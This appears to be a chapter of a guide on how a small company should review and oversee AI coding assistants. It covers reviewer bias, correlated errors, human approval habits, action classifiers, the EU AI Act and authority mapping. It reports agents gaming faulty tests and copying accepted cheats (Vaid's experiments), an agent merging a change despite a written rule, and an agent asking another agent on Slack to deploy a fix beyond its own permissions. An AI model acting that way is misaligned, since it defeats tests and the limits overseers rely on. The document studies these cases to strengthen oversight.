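The worst arrangement is for a model to judge its own work in the conversation where it produced it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the same code or action both when it appeared earlier in the conversation as the model's own output and when a user presented it in a new conversation. Models were often more lenient toward what appeared to be their own work, especially when the code was wrong. In one test, they were five times more likely to approve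 a patch (a proposed code change) that had followed a malicious planted instruction.

The bias also made models worse at telling good patches from bad ones. In a new conversation, a correct patch had a 99% chance of being rated higher than an incorrect one. This fell to 89% when the model wrote and rated the patch in a single response. Just telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. The review assistant should therefore start every review in a new session, even if it runs on a different model from the application assistant.

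A new session may not remove every bias a model has toward its own work, but the evidence that models generally prefer their own work is mixed. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early studies confused preference with quality, since a strong model that prefers its own answers to a weaker model's may be right. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested four models on revisions that a program could check and found little or no preference for their own work. A more serious problem is that a second model may make the same mistakes as the first.

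### Can it test the change, and can it change the rules?

A reviewer that only reads a change may accept the author's reasoning along with the code. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found reviewers that trusted misleading descriptions and code comments. The reviewers also rarely ran code, and even the best model did so in only 9.7% of its turns.

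Ruth should give the review assistant Tomasz's original request, the changed code and a way to run it, but leave out the application assistant's explanation. The reviewer also needs tests that the application assistant can't see or edit. For the double-booking bug, one of these could check whether two learners can be booked into the same car at several times, including some that aren't in the application assistant's own tests. The reviewer could run a database script on the test database and compare the number of bookings before and after.

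The fourth condition rules out any reviewer that can edit the required checks, widen its own list of file paths or add itself as an approver. It also bars the reviewer from approving anyone else's changes to those settings. If the application assistant proposes dropping a required test and the review assistant approves, together they have made a decision that Ruth reserved for herself. Ruth should therefore leave the files that define checks and workflows off the reviewer's list of paths.

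### How many faults do AI reviewers catch?

The most direct test of AI approvers had recent models accept or reject finished work. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 patches that other agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed a standard set of tests. Stricter tests and a later check of the labels classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. The reviewers could read the code and run their own tests but had no internet access. Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering.

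| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted at low / medium / high effort | Correct patches rejected at low / medium / high effort | Average cost per review at high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% / 47% / 45% | 6% / 6% / 6% | $0.12 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% / 60% / 49% | 6% / 9% / 9% | $0.05 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% / 64% / 51% | 6% / 20% / 11% | $0.01 |

Even the best setting accepted almost half the wrong patches. However, these were unusually hard cases because they had all passed the standard tests. For 32 of the 55 patches labelled wrong, the original request may also not have required the behaviour that the failing test checked, so accepting some of them may have been reasonable.

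At low effort, Opus accepted 18 patches without any recorded reasoning, and six of them were wrong. Approval from a reviewer at that setting may be very weak evidence that a patch is correct, so whoever grants approval authority should also specify the effort setting.

The value of an approval also depends on how many of the incoming changes are wrong. Shen and colleagues calculate that if 16.7% of patches are wrong, 83.3% of those merged without review would be correct, compared with 91.2% of those approved by Opus at high effort. That is a real improvement for twelve cents, but about one in eleven approved patches would still be wrong.

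Yang and colleagues tested whether AI reviewers could find known bugs. They traced bugs that people had confirmed and fixed back to the pull requests that introduced them, then asked the reviewers to examine those pull requests without saying that anything was wrong. On the public test of 1,000 such tasks, the best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, named 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before merging and 64.2% of those found only afterwards, counting its top five comments. The test didn't ask for a verdict or measure false alarms, so it is better evidence of how well an assistant can comment on work than of how well it can approve it.

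In the same study, reviewers missed more bugs in large changes and in changes that mixed several kinds of file. They also did worse when finding a bug required knowledge of other parts of the program. Performance fell by up to 25.5% on a large company's private code, where more of the bugs required such knowledge. Ruth can improve her reviewer's chances of catching bugs by having the application assistant submit small pull requests, each with one purpose.

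Other tests give much lower figures. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the strongest reviewers found about a third of known defects, while Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product, found 8.1%. Published detection rates therefore range from 8% to 80%, depending on the product, the code and what counts as finding a defect.

Ruth needs to know how often the review assistant is wrong in her own lane. Yang and colleagues recommend that teams build a test from their own repository's history. Tomasz could take bugs the company has already fixed, reintroduce each one on a separate branch, and mix them with changes known to be sound. He would record how many faulty changes the assistant approves and how many sound ones it rejects. Until he has done this, the assistant's verdicts should be advisory.

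### What does a second reviewer add?

If two reviewers each miss 20% of faults independently, and either can block a change, only 4% of faults (0.2 × 0.2) get past both. The share can be higher in practice because some faults are hard for every reviewer to see.

Let q be the share of faults that each of two reviewers misses, and let r be the correlation between their misses. If a reviewer scores 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, its average score is q and the variance is q(1 − q). The product of the two reviewers' scores is 1 only when both miss, so its average is the share of faults that both miss.

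The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance. The product of the averages is q². The covariance is r times the two standard deviations, which are both √(q(1 − q)), so it equals r·q(1 − q). This gives:

**share of faults both miss = q² + r·q(1 − q)**

If each reviewer misses 20% of faults (q = 0.2) and the correlation between their misses is 0.5 (r = 0.5), the probability that both miss a fault is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12. The pair therefore misses 12% of faults, three times the 4% it would miss if the reviewers' misses were independent. The second reviewer catches 80% of all faults but only 40% of those the first one missed.

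Several studies have measured how much models' errors overlap, mostly on questions with fixed answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. On a legal test in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

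Adding more reviewers helps little if they tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on judging how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine votes worth about as much as two independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never be unanimously wrong. The best single model did about as well as the panel or better.

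Choosing a reviewer from a different developer helps less than people might expect. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) had 15 models judge whether fixed claims were true. In judgements read from the models' internal activity, errors correlated at 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 between families. But pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of the false claims, and mixed pairs both accepted 8.9%. With a second way of reading the judgements, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

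Gorbett and colleagues use a version of the formula that gives each reviewer its own miss rate, and it shows why a reviewer's accuracy usually matters more than its family. Two reviewers from the same family that each miss 20% of faults, with a correlation of 0.36, would both miss the same fault about 10% of the time. Replacing one with a reviewer from another family that misses 40% would raise this to about 13%, even if the correlation fell to 0.26. Ruth should choose the more accurate reviewer and prefer a different family only when two are about equally accurate.

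People and AI reviewers may overlap less in the bugs they catch. In the test by Yang and colleagues, people had caught half the bugs before merging, the best AI reviewer caught 71.9%, and together they caught 82.1%. The formula gives a correlation of about 0.17 for these figures. This estimate is rough because the 50% figure for people results from how the researchers built the test, but it helps Ruth decide when Tomasz should read a change that the review assistant has already approved.

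Ruth assumed earlier that a review catches 60% of faults, so q is 0.4. With a correlation of 0.17, about 20% of faults would get past both Tomasz and the assistant, so adding his review to the assistant's would catch another 20% of all faults. At the earlier fault rate of 3% and review cost of $5, his review pays for itself only if the average fault costs more than about $830. The average for all application code was $2,000, but that includes login and payments. In the rest of the code, where a fault might only put a button in the wrong place, the assistant's approval can be enough.

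These correlations come from other people's tests, most of which didn't involve code. Ruth can measure the overlap directly by giving both reviewers the same planted faults and counting those that neither catches. She should count false alarms as well, because either reviewer can hold up a change that needs two approvals. If each wrongly rejects 6% of sound changes, the pair could reject up to 12%.

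### How a wrong approval spreads

The calculations so far treat each fault as a separate loss. When assistants can see one another's accepted work, a wrong approval can also lead them to repeat the fault. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An agent could honestly submit correct code or report the faulty test, or it could cheat, for example by making its program recognise the test's input and return the expected wrong answer. Agents in teams could also open a record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected.

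Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In the first team experiment, 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a later experiment, Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, which reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

Good reviewing didn't fully prevent cheating from spreading either. An AI reviewer that replaced the automatic check approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats in the record went on to cheat. Other assistants can apparently learn a method from rejected work too. Vaid didn't test whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop this.

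Warnings worked much better when the cheat had not been labelled accepted. After an honest teammate posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record showed a cheat without a label, compared with 82% if the cheat was labelled accepted. Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before acceptance. At the booking company, the review assistant should therefore post its concerns and wait for the hidden tests before it approves anything.

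If Tomasz finds that an assistant wrongly approved a change, undoing the merge may not be enough. He should also fix the test that let the change through and start the other assistants in new sessions. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%.

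The results varied greatly between models. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found more copying by an earlier Claude model than by an OpenAI one, so the ranking may depend on the setting. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The figures are a good reason to count possible copies when estimating the loss from a wrong approval, though they don't predict how often copying would happen in ordinary work.

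### Models that approve single actions

Some systems use a model to approve individual actions, such as running a command, before they happen. One example is Auto Mode in Anthropic's Claude Code, which became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system for approving an AI assistant's actions. Fixed rules allow actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project folder. Most other actions go to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks them. It first makes a quick decision that leans toward blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it flagged. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the system refers the decision to a person.

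The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages it has read. This keeps the agent's arguments for a dangerous command, and any instructions planted in a web page, from reaching the classifier. When one agent passes work to another, the classifier checks the handover first. The receiving agent would treat the instruction as the user's, so an unauthorised request would be harder to spot later.

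At launch, the system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. The quick first stage alone would have missed 6.6% of the real cases, but it would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" a pull request doesn't give permission to overwrite its history.

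Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares Auto Mode with human approval. The company showed each of 1,053 paid testers one dangerous command among their normal permission requests. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while Auto Mode stopped 89%. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. In a separate test with attacks designed to defeat Auto Mode's classifier, improvements reduced the classifier's miss rate from 12% to 7%.

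OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that reviews any action that would reach outside the sandbox, an isolated workspace. This reviewer approved 99.1% of such requests in a sample of real work that users had approved. In artificial tests, it blocked 90.3% of actions that went beyond the user's wishes and 99.3% of those caused by planted instructions. Both companies tested their own products, and neither presents its system as a guarantee.

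These systems check whether an action is safe and authorised, but not whether the resulting work is correct. Auto Mode lets an agent edit code inside the project folder without consulting the classifier, so it would not catch a double-booking bug introduced there. The review assistant would still have to examine the finished change.

Action approval also can't replace limits on access. If the database assistant attempted ten dangerous commands in a year and the classifier had an independent 89% chance of catching each one, there would be about a 69% chance that at least one got through. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Ruth could use Auto Mode for work on code branches and the test database, where she can undo mistakes.

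## Which decisions should stay with a person?

A person should decide what the assistants work on, which risks the company accepts and who holds authority, and should approve any change that could do damage the company couldn't repair. People disagree about whether a person should also approve every routine change. Duncan Grazier, who runs a software project with a team of agents, doesn't let any of them merge anything. Martin Monperrus, a computer scientist at KTH in Stockholm, argues that the drawbacks of mandatory human review of agents' code already outweigh the benefits.

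### The case for keeping every merge with a person

*Only the Human Merges* (Grazier, 2026) describes Whelk, a server with apps for phones and computers. Grazier is the only person on the project. The project had 2,364 commits in its first 108 days, 1,551 of which list a model as co-author. Agents write the code, run the checks and respond to reviews, while a panel of reviewer agents reads every change and posts its findings.

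Five decisions stay with Grazier. No agent can merge a change. An agent can mark its task as "in review", but only Grazier can close it. Agents may add ideas to a backlog, and Grazier picks which to do next. Agents may not answer their own questions, so when one needs a decision, it writes one concrete question and the task moves to Grazier's queue. A release goes out only when a person or a timer starts it.

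Grazier's reason is that an agent can find a problem but can't decide that it is acceptable. Suppose a reviewer agent finds that the app loses a draft when a phone goes offline. Whether to release the app anyway depends on what the project has promised its users and how much their annoyance matters, and more testing won't settle that.

The rule against merging was at first only a written instruction to the agents, and on 24 September an agent merged a change anyway. Four days later Grazier changed the server's permissions to block any agent from merging, and no agent had merged a change since then as of mid-November. The rule against writing comments in the code remained a written instruction, and after seven weeks there were about 1,200 new comments. Grazier found that each was a small exception with a plausible local reason, and concludes that a rule should either be enforced by machine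 or left to the agent's discretion.

A default setting can also take a decision away from people. *AI Agent Governance* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes a test of GitHub's documented recipe for automatically merging updates to outside code that a program uses. Mikhalev, who looks after more than 100 repositories with agents and no human colleagues, tried the recipe in October in a test repository with no branch rules. It merged a pull request with a failing check in two seconds, because no rule required that check to pass. GitHub's documentation advises adding such a rule, and once Mikhalev added one, the same command waited.

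Whelk's arrangement makes Grazier the bottleneck, and Grazier accepts this as the right limit for software that holds private data. To keep the reading manageable, the agents work on one branch at a time, each change has fewer than 1,500 hand-written lines, and a change opened in the morning should merge the same day. Agents may not even propose that Grazier check only a sample or let some kinds of work through on tests alone. Grazier gives no figures for how many faults this reading catches.

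### The case against mandatory human review

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) starts with what human review achieved before agents existed. Studies at Microsoft found that reviewers mostly commented on style and small improvements and seldom caught deep errors of logic. Developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review and often wait more than a day for a response to their own code.

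Monperrus then argues that agents can serve every purpose of review. An agent can look for defects using the whole file, the tests and each function's history, then write a fix and rerun the tests. It can enforce house style. It can also explain each change to the rest of the team, which is how colleagues used to learn about one another's code.

Monperrus calls it a dead end to have agents write code and people review it. Agents produce long, plausible changes whose errors are hard to see by reading. A person approves them because the code looks right, the tests pass and careful review would take too much effort. Faster agents also lengthen the review queue, leaving less time for each change.

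The last step in Monperrus's argument is that as agents catch more faults, fewer remain for a person to find, while an hour of that person's time costs as much as before. In the rule p × d × L > c, Monperrus claims that d, the share of faults a human review catches, has become too small to justify c for most changes. An independent agent should review those changes instead, and people would step in when an agent reports uncertainty or a change crosses a set risk threshold. Monperrus still reserves for people high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable.

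This argument draws on existing studies and includes no new experiment. Much of the evidence of agents' ability comes from tests of fixing bugs, which is a different task from judging someone else's fix. The claim that people rubber-stamp agents' code cites a 2015 paper, written before coding agents existed. Monperrus admits that a model may silently approve a faulty change, and proposes requiring several independent agents to agree. This would help less than it seems to, because models' errors overlap so much. Monperrus also concedes that nobody has a complete defence against instructions hidden in the code under review.

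Monperrus and Grazier disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, since both keep high-stakes changes with a person. They disagree about ordinary bug fixes. Monperrus shows at most that agents can inspect these fixes, which doesn't answer Grazier's point about who may accept a known problem. But if people approve fixes without looking, they aren't weighing any problems, and Grazier's rule would add little except delay.

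### Do people look before they approve?

Public records show little human review of agents' code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular GitHub repositories. It found no recorded review for 61.4% and visible human participation in only 15.9%.

Those figures reflect the repositories more than the agents. In repositories that had pull requests from both agents and people, a person visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of people's. But people alone reviewed 8.1% of the reviewed agent pull requests, compared with 25.2% of the reviewed human ones. Instructions to an agent, such as to fix a formatting error, made up 25.9% of human comments on agents' work and 1.6% of those on people's work.

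Duma and colleagues counted a bare "looks good to me" as human review, though such a comment might follow ten minutes of careful reading or none. They couldn't detect people who read a change and left no comment, and they didn't measure whether any of the reviews caught faults.

The best recent evidence about habits is a survey in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026). They recruited users of coding agents in August and September 2026 through social media, referrals and Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. They kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, failed attention checks, suspected bots and answers completed too quickly. The sample doesn't represent all developers, and people may misreport their habits.

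Of these developers, 69% agreed that reading line by line can't keep up with agents' output. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

Wu and colleagues also asked about seven kinds of action that agents request permission for, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands. 64% of respondents often approved at least one kind without close review. The rate was 61% among those who carefully read most or all of the agents' code and 67% among everyone else, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Tomasz may therefore read every line of a script and still approve the command that runs it without checking that command closely.

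Developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Of these developers, 70% often did so for some kind of action, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, though a survey can't show what caused it. Some of these approvals were probably sensible, since a familiar, harmless command needs little review.

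Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. That rate alone is weak evidence that users are careless, because a careful person would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe. Better evidence comes from Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands, in which paid testers stopped about 17% of those commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

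Approval prompts are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

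### Fatigue and complacency

Two different processes wear down a reviewer's attention. One is what Anthropic calls approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop looking closely. The other is complacency, in which a reviewer who almost never finds a fault gradually stops expecting one.

Tomasz is at risk of complacency in the database lane, which matters most. The assistant there makes about fifty changes a year and gets 1% of them wrong, so he can expect one fault every two years. If he approved every script unread, he would still be right 99 times in 100, and he would have no sign that he had stopped checking. Careful reading takes the same effort each time and nearly always ends in approval. He also loses practice. Wu and colleagues cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* for the point that the less often a system fails, the less practised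 people become at catching the failures that remain.

A more reliable assistant can therefore reduce the faults that reach customers by less than one would expect from its error rate. Suppose an assistant's fault rate falls from 3% to 1%. If Tomasz still caught 60% of faults, the share of changes that reached customers with a fault would fall from 1.2% to 0.4%. If he caught just 20% because he so rarely found anything, it would fall only to 0.8%.

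The way to reduce approval fatigue is to ask people for fewer approvals. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure of an 84% drop in permission prompts from letting agents act freely inside a sandbox. This approach works only if someone has set up the sandbox correctly.

An "always allow" button also cuts prompts, but it can grant far more access than the user intended. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said before a trial that they used the button simply to get rid of prompts. The paper's system limits each "always allow" to a boundary, such as one folder or one company's email addresses. Ruth could grant the same kind of limited permission whenever the assistants keep asking to do something harmless.

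Sending a reviewer fewer requests won't cure complacency, because faults will still be rare. Planting test faults gives the reviewer something to find. It also helps to give Tomasz a task whose result he has to look at, such as running the database script on the test copy himself. If he only checks that the assistant's own tests passed, he is repeating the automated check. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, found that some treated test results as a guarantee that code was correct.

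### A budget of 18 reviews a day

Tomasz can review only a limited number of changes carefully, so Ruth should plan how to use his time. If he can spend three hours a day on reviews and a careful one takes ten minutes, he can do 180 ÷ 10 = 18 careful reviews a day. Reviewing 25 changes a day, the figure given earlier, would leave him about seven minutes for each.

The assistants produce about 40 changes a day: 20 help-page edits based on the company's own notes, three help-page edits based on customers' messages, and 17 merges of application code. Three of those merges touch login, payments or personal data. A script for the live database arrives about once a week and takes 30 minutes to check.

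Tomasz's time should go where it prevents the most loss. The table uses the earlier fault rates and splits the average loss of $2,000 for application code into $9,000 for the sensitive parts and $500 for the rest. It assumes that he catches 60% of faults when he reviews code alone, but raises the share caught by only 20 percentage points when a review assistant of known accuracy has already checked the code. All the figures are invented.

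| Lane | Number of changes | Loss prevented per review while the assistant is unmeasured | Loss prevented per review once the assistant can approve | Cost of his review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live database | 1 a week | $600 | $600 (the assistant doesn't approve here) | $15 |
| Login, payments, personal data | 3 a day | $162 | $54 | $5 |
| Other application code | 14 a day | $9 | $3 | $5 |
| Help pages from the company's notes | 20 a day | $0.60 | $0.60 (the assistant doesn't approve here) | $5 |

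At first, nobody knows how many faults the review assistant catches, so Tomasz should approve all 17 merges himself, which takes 170 minutes. On the day the database script arrives, he needs 200 minutes, so two ordinary merges have to wait, and the backlog clears two days later. If the application assistant produced one more merge a day, the backlog would never clear.

When the 18 reviews are used up, the remaining changes should wait, and the application assistant should stop opening pull requests until Tomasz catches up. Shortening each review instead would weaken the approvals without anyone having decided to weaken them. Grazier's answer to a long queue is to cut the work into smaller pieces, which makes each review quicker but increases the number of reviews. Reviewers may also need more than one pass. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations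 in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

Once the review assistant has earned approval authority, Tomasz can stop approving ordinary code, because his review prevents $3 of loss and costs $5. He still approves the three sensitive merges a day and the weekly database script, which together average 36 minutes a day. He could spend another 20 minutes checking two ordinary merges to see whether the assistant still catches what it should. He can spend the rest of the three hours on his own work.

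Ines still approves the three help pages based on customers' messages, and Ruth and Tomasz still do the work that no assistant may touch.

Choosing the next task and answering an assistant's questions usually take a minute or two, so the company should follow Grazier and keep both with a person. These are also the points where people most often have something to add. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, 51% because it had changed more than they asked, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky command. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, compared with 3% of permission requests. Users may reject a plan only because they prefer a different one, but the rejections suggest that they read the plans. Tomasz should therefore approve a short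 plan before work begins on a sensitive change, as well as the finished code.

The company can depart from Grazier's rule for ordinary merges because a typical fault costs $500 and Tomasz can undo the change. Merging at the company also releases the code to customers, so this exception removes two of the five decisions from human control. A project that stored medical records or private messages would have good reason to keep both with a person.

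Ruth should settle this list for all three people instead of leaving it to each person's habits. Wu and colleagues found that differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much freedom they gave agents, while the kind of work, such as testing or security, explained only 2.1%.

### Where the law requires a person

Some decisions need human oversight regardless of budget. The main rule in the European Union is Article 14 of the AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems. Euronews (2025) gives analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications as examples. An assistant that writes code for booking driving lessons does none of these, but a company that sells software for marking school exams would have to check whether the rule applies.

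The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to this must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each output. It comes closest for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm such an identification before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

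These duties do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, originally scheduled for 2 August 2026, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), did not change the wording of Article 14, but it lets the Commission limit the Act's requirements for some regulated products if other EU law already protects people at least as well.

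Article 14 also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of that bias. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew of problems with agents were no more careful with approvals, which partly supports this criticism. A company that falls under Article 14 should therefore also limit how many decisions each overseer handles and measure how many errors they catch.

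Contracts, auditors and other organisations' rules may also require a named person. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that open-source projects have introduced policies that generally allow AI help but require disclosure, human involvement and accountability. If the application assistant prepares a fix for one of those projects, Tomasz has to follow its policy, even when the expected loss wouldn't justify ten minutes of his time.

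## Who can do what once the assistants work together?

Ruth's table lists what each assistant may do directly. The four assistants may be able to do more together, because one can ask another for help, and because code that one writes can later run with access that the assistant lacks. To find out who could delete a booking, Ruth has to work backward from the deletion and look for every combination of people and assistants that could cause it.

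### Permission and authority

Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* distinguishes a program's permissions, which cover what it may do directly, from its authority, which covers every effect it can cause, including through other programs. In their example, Alice may read a system file and Bob may not. If Alice sends Bob copies, Bob can read the file's contents, although no list of permissions shows this. Bob's authority depends on Alice's permissions to read the file and to send Bob messages, and on whether Alice passes the text along.

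An administrator can look up the permissions but has to predict whether their holders will be willing to use them. Permissions alone can therefore prove that Bob will never get access, or show only that he might.

Anthropic ran into this problem with an agent that investigates faults in its live systems. Clinton explains in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that the agent only had permission to read the live systems' logs, write new documents and post in company channels. It sometimes wrote the code for a fix, but it couldn't deploy one. After a model upgrade, the agent messaged another Claude agent, which could write code, on Slack and asked it to push the fix. Nobody had told it to do this. The change still needed human review, which caught it.

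The seemingly harmless permission to post on Slack gave the agent a possible route to whatever the other agents there could do. Clinton mentions a new model before the request, but no change in permissions. Clinton concludes that an agent's access includes its access to other agents, and that limits should restrict what an agent can access and do instead of relying on instructions or on beliefs about what a model can do. Anthropic's agents still talk to one another on Slack, and the company logs every message between them. This is one company's account of a single event, so it doesn't show how common such requests are.

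### From outcomes to groups

Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, propose a way to find such routes before anyone uses them.

The method starts with a list of outcomes that matter. Each outcome is defined by its result, such as "the client has received the payment", regardless of which tool produces it. The list must also state when each outcome is complete. For example, a deployment is complete only once the running application has changed, so updating the repository isn't enough.

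For each outcome, the assessor then looks for groups of principals that can bring it about together but would fail if any one member dropped out. An outcome can have several such groups, or none.

The paper illustrates this with three versions of a bank that wants to compensate a client. In bank A, the case handler has no access to payments. In bank B, the handler can pay the client directly. In bank C, the handler can only request payments, and a separate reviewer can only approve them.

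Three measures summarise the groups:

- System authority is the share of the listed outcomes that at least one group can bring about.
- Authority separation is the average size of the smallest group, counting only the outcomes that some group can bring about.
- Principal authority measures one person or assistant. For each outcome, take the smallest qualifying group that includes this principal and divide 1 by the number of members. The score is 0 if there is no such group. Then average the scores over all the listed outcomes.

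With compensation as the only outcome on the list, the banks compare as follows:

| Bank | Smallest group | System authority | Authority separation | Handler's principal authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 0 | Undefined | 0 |
| B | Handler | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | Handler and reviewer | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |

Bank C can do everything bank B can, but the handler can no longer do it alone.

The same arithmetic works for a long list. Chen and colleagues tested OpenAI's Codex against 599 outcomes in a mode where it asks the user for approval. The assistant could bring about 318 of them alone and 279 together with the user, while two were out of reach. Its principal authority was therefore:

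**(318 + 279/2) / 599 = 0.764**

The user, who took part only by approving, scored (279/2) / 599 = 0.233. These scores are not shares of a fixed total, so if two assistants can each delete a file alone, both score 1 for that outcome.

### What 13 configurations made possible

Chen and colleagues applied the method to 13 configurations of three coding agents: Codex, OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI. The 599 outcomes ranged from reading private files to granting access and deploying software. The researchers studied the products' source code to find the routes and ran tests on systems they had prepared.

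| Configuration | Outcomes within reach | By one principal | By two | By three | Authority separation | Main assistant's authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Ask for approval | 597 | 318 | 279 | 0 | 1.47 | 0.764 |
| Codex, Approve for me | 597 | 318 | 279 | 0 | 1.47 | 0.764 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 599 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Build | 537 | 537 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.896 |
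| OpenCode, Plan | 537 | 537 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.896 |
| Gemini, Default | 552 | 79 | 473 | 0 | 1.86 | 0.527 |
| Gemini, Default with model review | 552 | 11 | 68 | 473 | 2.84 | 0.338 |
| Gemini, Auto-edit | 552 | 170 | 382 | 0 | 1.69 | 0.603 |
| Gemini, Auto-edit with model review | 552 | 11 | 159 | 382 | 2.67 | 0.364 |
| Gemini, Yolo | 552 | 545 | 7 | 0 | 1.01 | 0.916 |
| Gemini, Yolo with model review | 552 | 11 | 534 | 7 | 1.99 | 0.468 |
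| Gemini, Plan | 76 | 69 | 7 | 0 | 1.09 | 0.121 |
| Gemini, Plan with model review | 76 | 11 | 58 | 7 | 1.95 | 0.071 |

Codex's Full Access mode adds only two outcomes to the 597 that the system could already reach, but it lets the assistant bring about every reachable outcome alone. In the approval modes, the assistant could bring about 53% of the reachable outcomes alone.

OpenCode's Plan mode restricts the main agent's ordinary file editing, but the same 537 outcomes can be reached as in Build, the mode for doing the work, because other permitted methods lead to the same results. Each outcome takes only one agent. Gemini's Plan mode stops the agent from running general commands, which rules out most outcomes and leaves 76. A team that chose a mode by its name would get very different protection from these two products.

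Turning on Gemini's model review doesn't change the number of reachable outcomes, but nearly all of them then require the reviewer to take part. In Yolo mode, which rarely asks the user anything, the assistant can bring about 545 outcomes alone. With model review on, it can bring about only the 11 that finish before the reviewer sees them.

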